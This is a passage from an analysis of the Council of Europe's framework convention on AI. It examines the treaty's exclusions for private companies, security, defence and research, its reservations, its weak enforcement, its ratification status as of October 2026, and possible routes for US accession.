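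Some of the convention's flexibility predates these disputes. A 2020 feasibility study had already suggested a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to each state. Its reasons were that detailed rules might be premature, that states would be more willing to join, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation, none of which is a constitutional obstacle.

### Companies

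The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Under Article 3(1)(b), each party must also address the risks from all other private AI, but it can do so either by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

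According to the explanatory report, these measures can be administrative or even voluntary. A government can therefore meet the duty without passing a new statute, the need for which is usually the obstacle to treaty promises about private conduct. A US president without a majority in Congress could cite voluntary safety standards as evidence of compliance.

The drawback is that two parties to the same article can have very different obligations to each other. Hoxtell slightly overstates the case by describing the treaty as excluding the private sector, because a government that ignored private AI altogether would be in breach. But a breach would be hard to prove if the government had published some guidance and met with a few companies.

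### Security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. This exemption allowed the EU to join without its member states, although Portugal disputed that. It also leaves a serious gap, because it can cover secret surveillance, which is among the uses of AI that most threaten human rights. The convention does not specify who decides whether a system really protects national security, so in practice the government using it will decide.

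The explanatory report narrows the exclusion somewhat. The convention still covers ordinary policing, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when a government uses them for civilian purposes. Security activities must also comply with international law, but states already had that obligation.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention entirely. Its wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so it was not a concession to any one country's constitution. The exclusion still helps domestically in the United States, because nobody could plausibly argue that the convention limits armaments and therefore needs the special approval that arms limits require.

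Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This avoids a conflict with constitutional protections for research, including the First Amendment. The benefit may be accidental, because Hoxtell found that officials were mainly worried about stifling innovation.

The research exclusion would be a serious gap in an agreement on dangerous AI. A company could train the largest model ever built and remain outside most of the convention until it made the model available. Parties are still supposed to exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate". This exchange is the convention's nearest equivalent to the sample agreement's first duty, to report AI incidents.

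### Duties that depend on domestic law

Many of the convention's articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. A country whose existing laws already meet these requirements can ratify without passing implementing legislation, but ratification may then make no practical difference.

At least seven articles also refer to domestic law. Parties must apply the convention's principles "in a manner appropriate" to their legal systems. They must provide remedies for human rights violations only where their international obligations already require them, and in a way "consistent with" their domestic legal system. This wording would probably not change the US rule that people can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it.

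These phrases weaken the principle that domestic law is no excuse for breaking a treaty. If domestic law helps define the duty, a government can argue that it has not broken the treaty.

The Council of Europe rejects that reading. According to its explanatory report, the references to domestic law are not exemptions and matter only where domestic law protects human rights better than international law does. This fits the general article on protecting human rights but is hard to reconcile with the article on remedies, where the reference plainly limits what a party must do. The explanatory report is also not an authoritative interpretation, so a government could disagree with it.

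### Federal states and reservations

According to the explanatory report, the convention's definition of public authorities includes provincial and municipal bodies. The convention would therefore cover a city police department's facial recognition system. The federal governments of the United States and Canada cannot always make such bodies comply.

Article 33 lets a federal country address this problem with a reservation. Its central government remains bound, but where the states or provinces have the power to legislate and no constitutional duty to do so, it only has to inform them of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. State and local governments run most American policing and schooling, so a US reservation could leave out many of the AI systems that affect people's rights. No signatory had made such a reservation by October 2026.

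Article 34 forbids all other reservations. This could be a problem for the United States, which usually attaches a free-speech reservation to human rights treaties. The convention asks parties to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, and it mentions the labelling of AI-generated content. Courts could strike down a US law that pursued these aims too forcefully.

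The United States might not need a reservation, though. The explanatory report states that the article on public debate does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, and the Senate could add an understanding to the same effect. The ban on reservations does little to constrain governments because the text is already flexible. The disadvantage is that every party gets this flexibility, including those with no constitutional difficulty.

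### A conference instead of a court

Each party must report on its implementation within two years of joining, and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, which is the opposite of the sample agreement's fifth duty.

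This design should satisfy the constitutional courts that object to transfers of power, because no German or Irish judge would have to decide whether an international body may make law for the country. It also creates no rival to the EU Court of Justice. Countries outside the Council of Europe must help pay for the conference, but the explanatory report suggests that they can do so within a budget their legislature has approved, which would preserve the legislature's control of spending.

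Nobody can order a party to comply with the convention. National oversight bodies are supposed to make up for this, and they must be independent and have the necessary powers. But the explanatory report allows an oversight body to sit within a government department, provided it is sufficiently distant from the officials it supervises.

A court may still use the AI convention indirectly. Stoyanova notes that the European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. It could refer to the AI convention in a case about an unfair automated decision, but could not enforce the AI convention.

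### Three declarations

Only three signatories had declared how they would treat private companies by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

| | Norway | Ukraine | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | On signing, September 2024 | On signing, May 2025 | On ratifying, May 2026 |
| Private companies | Will apply the main chapters to them | Will take "other appropriate measures" | Will apply the main chapters through the AI Act and other EU law |
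| Territory | No statement | Excludes areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control | Wherever the EU treaties apply |
| Position in October 2026 | Had not ratified | Had not ratified | Had ratified, but the convention was not in force |

Norway's promise is the broadest, but it cites no law to implement it. The EU's is narrower, since it covers those who sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union and does not mention companies that only develop them. It is also more credible because the Council of the EU, which approved the declaration, could point to a detailed statute that had already been enacted.

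Ukraine did not specify its measures or explain its choice. It may have wanted to avoid new rules for its technology companies during a war, or to avoid committing itself before it had decided on a law. It can strengthen its declaration later, and Norway could weaken its own without leaving the convention.

### Why the convention is not yet in force

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). On 23 October the Dutch database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's.

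The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four other signatories have to ratify, including three member states. The 27 EU countries are staying out, which leaves 19 member states that could supply those three. All but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey had signed. The fourth ratification could come from another of the fifteen that signed, or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay.

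Some websites wrongly describe the convention as already in force. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the next month. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Four more ratifications in the first week of December would bring it into force on 1 April.

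Domestic law explains only part of the wait for ratification. British ministers, for example, could ratify after 21 sitting days without winning a vote, and could probably rely on existing law and voluntary measures for much of the convention. The more likely explanation is that few governments have treated ratification as urgent. Hoxtell observes that governments have become more interested in economic competition and national security since the negotiations began than in binding international rules.

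### How the United States could ratify

The United States signed on the first day but does not appear to have announced which legal form it would use to join. The Senate has the strongest claim to a vote, because the United States has normally handled human rights conventions as Article II treaties. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* described Senate approval of any major new human rights treaty as hard to imagine. The Senate's failure to approve the disability convention in 2012 supports this view.

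A future president might instead join by executive agreement, as President Obama did with the Minamata Convention on Mercury. The AI convention allows "acceptance" as well as ratification, and its strongest duties concern government agencies, which a president can instruct. The president could order federal agencies to comply, make the federal-state reservation, and declare that voluntary measures would cover companies.

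This route is possible but legally weak. The Biden order that supported the US negotiating position has been revoked, and a president could revoke any replacement just as quickly. Some of the required remedies and oversight powers might need a statute. Congress could provide one by approving the convention as a congressional-executive agreement. That would be more secure, but supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate.

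Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. A later president's decision to join might not last, because any party can withdraw by giving notice. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. If the United States were a party and a new president gave notice on 20 January 2029, its withdrawal would take effect on 1 May.

### Is the convention hollow?

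Many critics think the negotiators conceded too much. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged all member states to apply the convention fully to them. Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, said the text did not fully cover private-sector systems, which have the greatest impact (CAIDP's *statement on AI Committee draft recommendation for Council of Europe AI Treaty*). The group's *The CoE Convention on AI* also objects that non-member states helped draft the treaty while civil society was excluded.

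The companies' behaviour supports the critics. Hoxtell reports that they realised early that the treaty would have little effect on them, and that they sent far fewer representatives after the July 2023 draft.

Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Several EU governments, including France and Germany, preferred wide participation to an ambitious text. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, presented the AI convention as a legal standard with support on several continents (CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024)). The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention is an encouraging precedent because it also began in Europe and later attracted countries elsewhere.

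The defence would be more convincing if the countries that won the concessions had ratified the treaty. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan have all signed, but none had ratified by late October 2026, so weakening the treaty has so far gained only their signatures. The EU could have accepted stronger duties on companies with little difficulty, because its AI Act already regulates them.

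Calling the convention "hollow" is still too harsh. It creates no new human rights, as its explanatory report acknowledges, but it does create duties that many countries have not yet written into their AI laws. If an algorithm wrongly stopped someone's welfare payments, the government would have to give that person enough information to challenge the decision and a way to complain. This would help people in a country with no AI law, provided its oversight body had the staff and independence to act on complaints.
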